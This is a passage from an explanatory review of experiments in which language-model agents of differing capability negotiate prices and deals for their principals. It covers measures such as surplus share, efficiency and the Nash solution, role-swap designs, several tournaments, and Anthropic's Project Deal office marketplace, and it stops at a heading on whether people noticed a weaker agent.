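# Capability gaps and payoffs in negotiation between language-model agents

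## Negotiated payoffs and how a model's advantage is measured

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can bargain for people and firms. A user tells the model what to buy or sell and within what limits, and the model exchanges offers and messages with the other side until they agree or one of them gives up. A language model set up to pursue a goal over several steps is called an agent, and the person or firm it negotiates for is its principal. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum for small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers.

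When both sides delegate to agents, there may be a capability gap, meaning that one agent runs on a stronger model than the other, because one principal pays for a provider's best model and the other uses a cheap or old one. The stronger agent might find terms that suit both parties better, or it might get a better price at the other party's expense. It might also do no better, since a stronger model is not necessarily better at haggling. Most of the experiments that try to distinguish these cases date from 2025 and 2026, and they use similar names for different measures.

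### One sale in numbers

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) describes a haggling game between models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which an item costs the seller 40 to supply and is worth 60 to the buyer. Each agent knows only its own figure. These figures are the agents' reservation values, the worst terms each can accept without being worse off than with no deal. The prices between them form the bargaining zone. If the agents settle on 55, the seller gains 55 − 40 = 15 and the buyer gains 60 − 55 = 5. Their combined gain of 20 is the surplus, and the seller's share of surplus is 15/20, or 75%.

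The parties would still gain 20 between them at any other price, because the price cancels in the sum (p − 40) + (60 − p). The price divides the surplus, but its size depends only on whether they trade. Efficiency is the surplus realised as a fraction of the largest surplus possible. A sale at 55 has an efficiency of 100% and a breakdown has 0%. If nine out of ten such pairs reach a deal, the ten together realise 90% of the possible surplus.

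*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) reported trade and price separately for two agents that both ran on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The agents traded about 92% of the time, and the price deviated from the midpoint between cost and value by about 8.7% of the gap between them. On the same measure, a price of 55 in the example deviates by 25%, in the seller's favour.

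### Three routes to a higher payoff

An agent can raise its principal's payoff by creating more surplus, by taking a larger share of it, or by avoiding deals that fail or lose money. When price is the only issue, the surplus from a trade is fixed, so a better price for one party is an equal loss for the other.

Negotiating over several issues lets the parties make trades that help both sides. Suppose the buyer would pay 8 more for delivery this week, and fast delivery costs the seller an extra 3. Including fast delivery raises the surplus from 20 to 25. At a price of 59, the seller gains 59 − 43 = 16 and the buyer gains 68 − 59 = 9, so both do better than in the plain sale at 55. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that when a contract combines a price with terms such as delivery time or lease length, the price only redistributes surplus, while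 terms that the parties value differently can create it.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 55 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sale at 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sale at 59 with fast delivery | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Sale at 35 | −5 | 25 | 20 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finding such trades is difficult because each side knows only its own preferences. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave 23 pairs of business-school students a job-offer exercise with several issues. The pairs realised 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. In the same exercise, two GPT-5 agents reached 96.0% and two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached 75.4%.

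A larger surplus can make up for a smaller share. Half of a surplus of 25 is 12.5, slightly more than 60% of a surplus of 20. Readers therefore cannot tell from shares alone how well a principal did, or from a payoff alone whether it came at the other party's expense.

A model's share of the surplus can be measured only when the parties agree, so this measure alone leaves out failed deals. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as negotiators against a simulated counterpart. For episodes in which a bargaining zone existed, it split each model's average result into how often the model reached a deal and what fraction of the surplus it took when it did. GLM-5.1 took 72.1% per deal, the most of any model, but closed only 95.1% of the feasible deals. Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.9% and closed 99.3%, which left it level or slightly ahead overall, at 69.4% against 68.6%.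 The much weaker GPT-4o-mini took 36.3% per deal and closed about half of the feasible deals, for an overall result of 18.9%.

Sometimes an agent should refuse a deal. If the seller's agent accepts 35, the seller loses 5 and the buyer gains 25, but the total is still 20 and the efficiency is still 100%. Because efficiency does not reflect this kind of mistake, Liang and Xu counted loss-making contracts separately in their simulated supply-chain negotiations. The weakest of their three groups of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. Some negotiations also have no bargaining zone. If the item costs 50 to supply and the buyer values it at 40, any sale produces a combined loss of 10, so the best result is no deal.

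### The Nash bargaining solution

To judge whether an agent took more than its due, one needs a fair baseline, a division set by a stated principle. Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the feasible division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no deal. In the example the product is

(p − 40) × (60 − p) = 100 − (p − 50)²

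which is largest at a price of 50, where each party gains 10. At 55 the product falls to 75, and at 59 to 19.

Multiplying the gains penalises lopsided divisions, since the product is zero whenever one party gains nothing. The solution also doesn't depend on the units each side uses, because doubling all of the buyer's numbers doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. This is useful in games with several issues, where experimenters give each side its own points and a point for one side need not equal a point for the other. When the parties can pay each other money, the solution is to choose the deal with the largest total surplus and split that surplus equally. With fast delivery in the example, the price would be 55.5 and each side would gain 12.5.

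The baseline changes with the reservation values. If another buyer has already offered the seller 46, the seller's reservation value rises to 46 and the Nash price to 53. A seller who then gets 53 does so because of the other offer, and an experimenter who overlooked that offer would credit the agent with skill. The Nash solution also doesn't predict what good negotiators will do. In the standard theory of alternating offers, the more patient side gets more than half of the surplus even if both bargain perfectly.

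### How researchers measure capability

Capability means a model's general strength, measured outside the negotiation. If researchers instead ranked models by their bargaining payoffs, stronger models would earn more by definition.

One common yardstick is a public rating on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two ratings translates into an expected score, by a formula that *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) writes as

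E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where r_i and r_j are the ratings of players i and j. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only the difference counts, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it.

For language models, the usual pool is Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the platform, under its earlier name, when it had collected over 240,000 votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles Elo's, then rescales them to the range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". On this scale, a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model's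 answers in roughly 64% of comparisons. These comparisons don't resemble bargaining, because the models have no reservation values to protect and lose nothing by conceding.

Another measure is a model's place in its provider's product range. Liang and Xu sorted nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into flagship, mid-tier and baseline, which for OpenAI were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini respectively. These tiers are convenient but coarse. The baseline models belonged to an earlier generation, so comparing tiers mixes the effects of size and age, and one provider's baseline may match another's flagship. In these negotiations, Google's baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, realised 98.7% of the possible surplus, slightly more than the 98.2% realised by OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2.

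Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change its thinking budget, the amount of text it may generate as reasoning before it answers. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied both Arena ratings and thinking budgets in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Larger thinking budgets did not reliably improve bargaining results.

Stronger general models do not always bargain better. Ríos and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have very similar scores on general benchmarks, yet the smaller model earned far less in their games. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 obtained more of the surplus than its successor Opus 4.7, 69.4% against 66.0%. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google, obtained 64.0%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 60.6%. GPT-4o-mini's low ranking is less surprising. It did worse than a simple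 program that obtained 38.7% by giving up 30% of its remaining room with every offer. A general rating may therefore separate very weak negotiators from competent ones but rank the competent ones poorly.

### Why the models must swap roles

Suppose models A and B negotiate the same kind of sale many times. A gets 60% of the surplus as seller and 50% as buyer. An experimenter who ran only the games with A as seller would find that A gets 10 points more than an even split, while one who ran only the games with A as buyer would find no advantage.

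The two results can be explained by adding a model effect and a role effect to an even split. A averages 55% over both roles, so its advantage as a model is 5 points. Sellers also average 55% (60% when A sells and 50% when B sells), so the seller's role is worth another 5 points. The effects add up when A sells (50 + 5 + 5 = 60) and cancel when A buys (50 + 5 − 5 = 50). Separating them requires a role swap, which means repeating the negotiation with the models' roles exchanged.

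The additive reading assumes that A's advantage is the same in both roles. The two results cannot test this assumption, because a role effect and a model effect can always fit two numbers exactly. Games in which each model bargains with a copy of itself can test it. If the assumption holds, the seller should get 55% in both A against A and B against B. If the seller instead got 65% with A on both sides and 45% with B on both sides, A would be 15 points better than B as seller and 5 points worse as buyer, so its average advantage of 5 points would not describe either role.

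Real models do have strong and weak roles. Ríos and colleagues had six models each play 120 games as seller and 120 as buyer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet earned the second-highest payoff among the sellers but clearly underperformed as a buyer, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. When Liang and Xu had two providers' flagship models swap roles, the split of the surplus shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points. A swap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini shifted it by about 17 points. In the example with A and B, the swap moved the seller's share by 10 points, which was twice A's advantage. On the additive reading, a 17-point shift therefore corresponds to an advantage of 8 or 9 points for GPT-5.2.

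A negotiator's role is often tied to other conditions, such as who speaks first. In the haggling games of both Ríos and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, the seller always spoke first, so what looks like a seller's advantage may come from naming the first price. Zhu and colleagues balanced who spoke first within each pairing. Their statistical model predicts each share from the difference in the two models' negotiating skill, an effect of speaking first, and an effect of the role in that scenario. It adds these on a log-odds scale, which keeps the predicted shares between 0 and 100%.

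### Self-play, scripted opponents and mixed pairs

In self-play, every side of a negotiation runs on the same model. There is no capability gap, so an uneven average split must come from the role, the order of moves or some other feature of the game. Ríos and colleagues widened the bargaining zone in self-play step by step from 10 to 90. Sellers did better in narrow zones and buyers in wide ones, and the advantage passed from sellers to buyers at a width of about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The value of a role therefore depends on the game as well as the model, and a correction for role estimated in one game may be wrong in another. Researchers can also use self-play to measure how much surplus two equally capable agents create, but not to find out who would gain if only one of them improved.

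Scripted opponents make it easier to trace a result to the agent under test. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested every model on the same 1,800 episodes against a program with known reservation values and fixed rules for offers and acceptances. A language model worded the program's messages but did not influence its prices. Because the rules are known, the researchers could calculate how well an ideal negotiator would have done against the program, and the best models reached about 77% of that level. The drawback is that the program never accepts terms beyond its reservation value, so a strong agent cannot profit from the kind of mistakes that Liang and Xu observed in their baseline group.

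Success against a fixed opponent may not carry over to a market with live rivals. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggle over prices, and a matching procedure then determines who trades with whom. One carrier program, not a language model, was trained only in isolated negotiations. It beat all eight rival carrier programs when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, it found a partner in only 16% of rounds, down from 62%.

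Mixed pairs, in which the two sides run on models of different capability, test the effect of a gap directly, but the weaker side's share should be compared with what the stronger model gets in the same role, not with an even split. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller, and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% from the same kind of seller. The buyer's principal would therefore have gained only 2.7 points from using the better model, so most of the GPT-5-mini buyer's shortfall of almost 15 points from an even split has some other cause. The 2.7-point difference is also well below the 8 or 9 points that the additive reading of the role swap gives for this pair, which suggests that the reading fits these two models only loosely.

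In a mixed group of three or more agents, an agent's payoff depends on several counterparts at once. Researchers also measure how equally payoffs are distributed across the group, for instance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents receive the same payoff and rises as payoffs become more unequal.

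## Stronger against weaker models in price haggling

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a program in which two language models play one of three bargaining games. The first is the sale of an item that costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, a setup Ríos and colleagues later reused. The second is a multi-turn ultimatum game in which one player starts with $100 and proposes how to split it, the other can make counteroffers, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In the third, each player has plenty of one resource and little of another, and they trade to increase their totals. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played each other in every combination, with 60 games for each order of play. GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall. As a buyer it paid 41 on average, which left the seller a profit of 1 out of a possible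 20.

Claude 2.1, not GPT-4, was the best proposer in the ultimatum game, averaging more than $60 against each opponent. GPT-4 averaged about $60 as proposer against the two Claude models. Against GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, it averaged only $49.70, while GPT-3.5 averaged $54.50 as proposer against GPT-4. These last two averages each have a margin of error of $6.50, so the games show no advantage for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 as a proposer.

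GPT-3.5's mistakes sometimes hurt its opponent. In one game GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with trades that had it handing over money it did not have. While correcting the error, GPT-4 raised its offer to $70. Other mistakes hurt GPT-3.5 itself. In 20% of its sale games, it treated the production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get. A strong model's winning margin over GPT-3.5 may therefore come from the weaker model misreading the rules as well as from better bargaining.

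### Consumer goods with a known retail price

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues had agents haggle over real consumer products, such as an iPhone. Unlike the item in NegotiationArena's sale, these products have a market price. Both agents know the product's features and retail price. The buyer's agent must not exceed its budget, and the seller's agent must not sell below the wholesale price. Some budgets are above the retail price, and others are so low that no sale could satisfy both limits and the buyer should walk away.

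The buyer speaks first. After each exchange, one language model judges whether the buyer has accepted, refused or wants to continue, and another extracts the latest price from the seller's message. The main measure is the discount that the buyer obtains:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

Pei's team tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. To estimate what a weaker agent costs its principal, they used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the baseline. They replaced either the buyer or the seller with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison covers only negotiations that ended in a deal.

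| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Payment compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.09% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.27% | −6.9% |

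The last column is calculated from the average payments that the team reports. For the Qwen2.5 7B buyer, this gives an extra cost of 2.2%, slightly more than the 2.09% that the team printed. Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role, and weak sellers received about 7% to 14% less. The average payment in the baseline was $1.42 million, so these percentages mainly reflect the most expensive goods.

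The 14% is a fall in the payment, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. The profit would fall much further. For example, one of the products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale price of $21,596. At the baseline discount, the car sells for about $25,350 and the seller makes about $3,750. At the average discount GPT-3.5 conceded as a seller, the price is about $22,310 and the profit about $715, so a 12% lower price cuts the profit by 81%. At the average discount GPT-3.5 got as a buyer, the price is about $26,190, which is 3.3% more than in the baseline, and the buyer saves about $810 on the retail price instead of $1,650. These profits are rough because the team had a language model estimate the wholesale prices.

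Weak sellers may have lost more than weak buyers because they had more to lose. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled near the retail price, so a buyer who accepted the retail price without haggling would have paid only 6.5% more. A Camry seller who conceded down to the wholesale price would have received 14.8% less. Weak sellers' larger losses are therefore poor evidence that skill matters more in selling than in buying.

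### Broken budgets, overpayment and deadlock

Some agents made deals that went against their instructions. In Stanford HAI's example, a buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. As a buyer, Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations, and as a seller it went below the wholesale price in 7.9%. The rates were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

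These errors did not decline steadily with capability. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget in only 0.4% of negotiations, less often than any other model tested, while the more capable o3 did so in 2.7%. Almost all of the errors occurred with low budgets, and no buyer exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price.

When budgets were generous, some buyers made a different mistake and paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had disclosed it. The seller then based its offer on that figure, and the buyer accepted. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this, but every other model overpaid at least occasionally. Buyers also generally haggled less when they had more to spend. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budget settings with the most and the least haggling, so a principal with a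 large budget may get a worse price with the same model.

Deadlocks were most common among weak buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5 7B. A negotiation counted as a deadlock when the agents used up all their rounds without a deal or a refusal. Typically the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. A deadlock wastes the principals' time and computing, and it can also prevent a sale when a profitable deal exists.

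Pei's team combined these errors into a single index and compared it with a score for bargaining results. Across six models the correlation was −0.67, so better negotiators tended to make fewer errors. With only six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so this pattern could be due to chance.

### Newer models in NegotiationArena's games

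Ríos and colleagues reused NegotiationArena to test six models current in late 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model sold 20 times to each of the six, including itself, which gave 120 sales per model in each role and 720 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet sold well but bought poorly. Opening offers strongly predicted final prices.

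The most lopsided result was in the ultimatum game, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, as proposer, took an average of 83.35 out of 100 against GPT-4.1 mini, leaving its opponent at most 16.65. The Nash solution would give each player 50. In the 2024 experiment, the highest average for any proposer was 70.6, for Claude 2 against Claude 2.1.

Some of the 83.35 is due to the proposer's role. If the game runs to its eighth and last turn, the responder can only accept or refuse, so the proposer makes the final offer. A responder interested only in money should then accept any positive amount, and a proposer who anticipates this can hold out for nearly everything. So an equal split is a reasonable standard of fairness here but a poor prediction of how two skilled players would divide the money. The model also seems to matter, since Gemini 2.5 Pro earned noticeably more as proposer than the other models did.

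The resource exchange provides further evidence. A player's payoff is the change in its total number of items, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the 2024 games, the player who moved first usually lost. But Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently outperformed its counterparts when it moved first.

### A larger tournament with both roles

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations. Five models played both buyer and seller against each other and themselves. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, drawn from Craigslist and Amazon data. For 400 listings, some price could have suited both sides, and for the other 200 the agents should have walked away. The seller posted a price first, and the agents had up to ten rounds to reach a deal. They submitted binding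 offers separately from their messages, so the researchers did not need another model to interpret the conversation.

The table covers the 400 cases with a bargaining zone. Each figure is a model's share of the surplus multiplied by its deal rate, so failed deals lower it.

| Model | Surplus obtained as buyer | Surplus obtained as seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% | 60.0% |
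| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% | 37.9% |
| Average | 35.2% | 59.1% | 47.1% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second in both roles, while the other three changed places. Sellers obtained 24 points more than buyers on average. The best model's average over both roles was 22 points above the worst model's, so in this tournament the role mattered about as much as the choice of model.

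The seller's advantage also depended on which model was playing. In completed deals, the seller took 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself and 67.7% when o3 did. An o3 seller that takes two thirds of the surplus from a weaker buyer has therefore done no better than it would against another copy of o3.

In completed deals with an o3 seller, a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer got 11.6% of the surplus and an o3 buyer got 32.3%, so the stronger buyer got its principal about 21 percentage points more. Against an o3 buyer, a DeepSeek-V3 seller got 38.2% and an o3 seller got 67.7%, a difference of almost 30 points. As in the consumer-goods experiment, the weaker seller lost more than the weaker buyer, and the seller had a larger share to lose.

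Strong buyers also led weaker sellers to sell at a loss. In the 200 cases without a bargaining zone, GPT-4.1 sold below its reservation value in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. o3 never did so when selling to itself. GPT-4.1's average across all five buyers was only 2.3%, so its rate depended heavily on the buyer. Testing sellers only against mild buyers could miss this weakness.

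Roles also mattered in a comparison of older models. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o had an advantage of 19.1 to 20.0 points as the seller in English-language sales. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage as the seller but had one of 26.5 to 28.1 points as the buyer.

### Capability, provider and prompt

In the tournaments, some models reliably got better terms than others, but it is harder to show that general capability is the reason. Ríos and colleagues tested only one Anthropic model, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet's weakness as a buyer could come from how Anthropic trains its models or from something specific to that version. In the seven pairings that Pei's team used to estimate the monetary effect of a capability gap, DeepSeek-R1 was the only strong model, and all the weaker models came from other providers.

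Comparisons between models from the same provider are more informative. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer and 12 more as a seller. OpenAI's o3 scored 14 points more than its GPT-4.1 as a buyer and 19 more as a seller. Qwen2.5 14B got better terms than Qwen2.5 7B in both roles against DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1 in the newer NegotiationArena sales. In all four comparisons, the model that did better was the larger one or the one its provider offers as more capable. Even these pairs differ in more than general capability, since o3, for instance, generates reasoning before it answers, which may help with bargaining in particular.

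Pei's team made the only direct comparison with outside measures of capability. They combined each model's discounts as buyer, its resistance to discounts as seller and its total profit into one score. This score correlated at 0.93 with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and at 0.87 and 0.80 with results on mathematics and science tests. Its correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.53, partly because GPT-3.5 is large but old, and the sizes of some commercial models are guesses. The high correlations come from a small set of models that includes some very weak ones. They show that exam results separate GPT-3.5 from much better models, but they are weaker evidence that exam results predict which of two good models will get the better price.

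Each experiment also gave all its models essentially the same instructions, which may have suited some better than others. Bianchi and colleagues adjusted their prompts because Claude made many errors with the first version, and Ríos and colleagues kept those prompts for newer models. Pei's team deliberately did little tuning. Bergemann and colleagues gave every model expert advice on opening offers and concessions, and required a check of every deal against the agent's limit, but the models in their tournament still differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles under two quite different prompts, so its result is better supported than Claude 4.5 Sonnet's poor performance as a buyer, which was seen under only one.

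Some finer comparisons are imprecise because each pairing played few games. In the 2024 ultimatum games, the margins of error were between $2.50 and $9.10 even with 60 games per pairing. The newer sales had only 20 games per pairing, which would make the margins about 1.7 times as wide if the payoffs varied as much relative to the stakes. The averages over 120 games are more reliable than the results of any single pairing.

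Providers have since released successors to all the leading models in these tournaments. Liu and colleagues tested three of them in early 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini again had the highest overall score. However, they used the same model as both buyer and seller, so their scores don't measure the effect of a capability gap. Liang and Xu tested OpenAI models with different amounts of surplus at stake. They found that GPT-4o-mini was a less reliable buyer than the much newer GPT-5.2 but got more value when it succeeded, because GPT-5.2 agreed to deals that left more for the seller. A principal who buys through the more capable model therefore won't necessarily gain more.

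## Trades of real goods made by agents for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace where agents haggled over real people's belongings, and the people then met to exchange what their agents had agreed on. In the tournaments between models, by contrast, nobody owned the goods or wanted to buy them. Anthropic ran the market for one week in December 2025 among the staff of its San Francisco office. It also ran copies of the market in which some people had a weaker model than others, and it did not tell them.

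### How the marketplace worked

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each had a budget of $100. At the end, Anthropic gave each of them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The agents then traded without being able to consult the volunteers, who could not intervene.

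The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They took turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Offers had no fixed format, so the agents had to find trading partners and settle prices in ordinary prose. One volunteer, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When another agent offered to sell a ten-year-old folding bike for around $75, Rowan's agent pointed to the state of the tires and the latch and countered with $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

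Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Anthropic ran each kind of market twice so that luck in a single run would matter less. Participants could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but Anthropic did not tell them how the runs differed or which one was real until they had filled in a survey.

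In Run A, the only run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Every agent in that run used Opus, so nobody handed over goods on terms that a Haiku agent had negotiated. The evidence about the capability gap comes from the two mixed runs, whose deals were not carried out. Unlike in the tournaments, though, the goods in these runs existed and their owners had set their own prices.

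### More deals for Opus users

Anthropic estimated how having Opus instead of Haiku affected several outcomes. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|---|
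| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | The same person in the two mixed runs |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | The same seller in the two mixed runs |
| Price of 44 items that both models sold | +$3.64 | 0.011 | The same item in the two mixed runs |
| Price when Opus sells | +$2.68 | 0.030 | The same item across all four runs |
| Price when Opus buys | −$2.45 | 0.015 | The same item across all four runs |
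| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 | The same person in the two mixed runs |

The estimate of 2.07 extra deals comes from a regression with person fixed effects, which gives each participant a separate baseline and uses only departures from it. Suppose that Ann makes four deals with Haiku in one mixed run and six with Opus in the other, while Ben, who has brought many popular things, makes twelve with Haiku in each. The regression takes its estimate from people like Ann, who makes two more deals with Opus, because Ben's results contain no comparison between the models. Plain averages would favor Haiku, with 9.3 deals to 6 for Opus, because they include Ben's high counts.

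This removes the effect of anything that stayed the same for a person across both runs, such as the goods they offered and the instructions they gave. Models were assigned at random, so such differences would even out in a very large market, but among 69 people a few busy traders could skew the averages. When Anthropic also adjusted for general differences between the two runs, the estimate barely changed, to 2.11.

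Two extra deals are a lot in this market, where the agents made 782 deals over four runs. Since every deal involves two people, the average participant took part in between five and six per run. But part of the gap may be deals that moved from one group to the other. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the Opus group gains one deal and the Haiku group loses one, so the gap grows by two while the total stays the same. Upgrading everyone to Opus would therefore not necessarily add two deals per person. Run A, in which every agent was Opus, produced 186 deals, and the other three runs averaged about 199.

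The advantage is less clear for sales alone. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell when an Opus agent offered it, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 13 or 14 points, so the result is weak evidence for an effect. Sellers listed about eight items each, so 6.6 points amounts to roughly half a sale per seller. If the 2.07 extra deals include both purchases and sales, most of them were purchases.

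More purchases do not always leave a person better off. In the real run, one participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The short interviews did not always produce much detail, and he had no chance to stop the purchase.

### Prices for the same item

Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. Opus got $3.64 more on average, but the largest differences Anthropic describes are much bigger. The folding bike that Rowan's agent bought for $65 went to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent sold it. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. The Opus agent had asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while the Haiku agent had asked for $40 and accepted less after haggling.

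Some of the $30 difference for the ruby thus comes from the opening price, and some from rival bidders who appeared in one run. A single item like this also strongly affects an average over 44 items. If the ruby is one of the 44, the other 43 sold for only about $3.03 more on average with Opus.

A second estimate covers both sides of the sale. The regression gives each item its own baseline price, then adds one amount if the seller's agent runs on Opus and another if the buyer's agent does. It uses all 782 deals, but only the 161 items that sold at least twice allow a comparison. The all-Opus runs only help establish each item's usual price, since they include no other model. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The seller's figure is lower than $3.64 partly because this regression also controls for the buyer's model.

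Anthropic calls these amounts meaningful relative to the median price of $12. They are 22% and 20% of that price, but the mean price of $20.05 is a better comparison for an average difference, and they are 13% and 12% of the mean. Over five or six deals, they add up to about $14. The estimates are imprecise, as the p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's effect and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's.

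When both parties use Opus, the two effects nearly cancel, and the expected price is 2.68 − 2.45 = $0.23 higher than between two Haiku agents. An Opus seller gets the full $2.68 increase only from a buyer who uses Haiku, and who pays that much more for the same item. The regression assumes that the effects of the two models add up, so it can't show whether Opus has an extra advantage over a weak opponent.

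Buyers and sellers lost similar amounts by having the weaker model. Anthropic cites the consumer-goods experiment by Pei's team as reaching similar conclusions, but in that experiment weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. One explanation is that the imbalance came from the starting point of the haggling rather than from selling being harder. The similar losses here fit that explanation, because second-hand belongings have no retail price for two strong agents to settle near.

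Anthropic also gives plain averages, but these compare deals for different goods. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 per deal with Haiku buyers and $18.63 with Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 from the same-item regression. If Haiku buyers happened to buy more expensive items, they would seem to have bargained badly even if they had paid the usual price for each. The mean price in this market is far above the median, which suggests that a few expensive items raise the average considerably. In a group of 50 deals, replacing one $12 item with a $150 item raises the average by $2.76. The regression avoids this problem by comparing sales of the same item.

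The same-item figures also have a weakness, since they cover only items that sold. Anthropic points out that the agents did not choose their deals at random. If Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, such as a buyer who badly wanted the item, the figures would overstate how much better they bargained once a negotiation had begun. This matters for explaining the advantage, but less for the principal, who gets the higher price either way.

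### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

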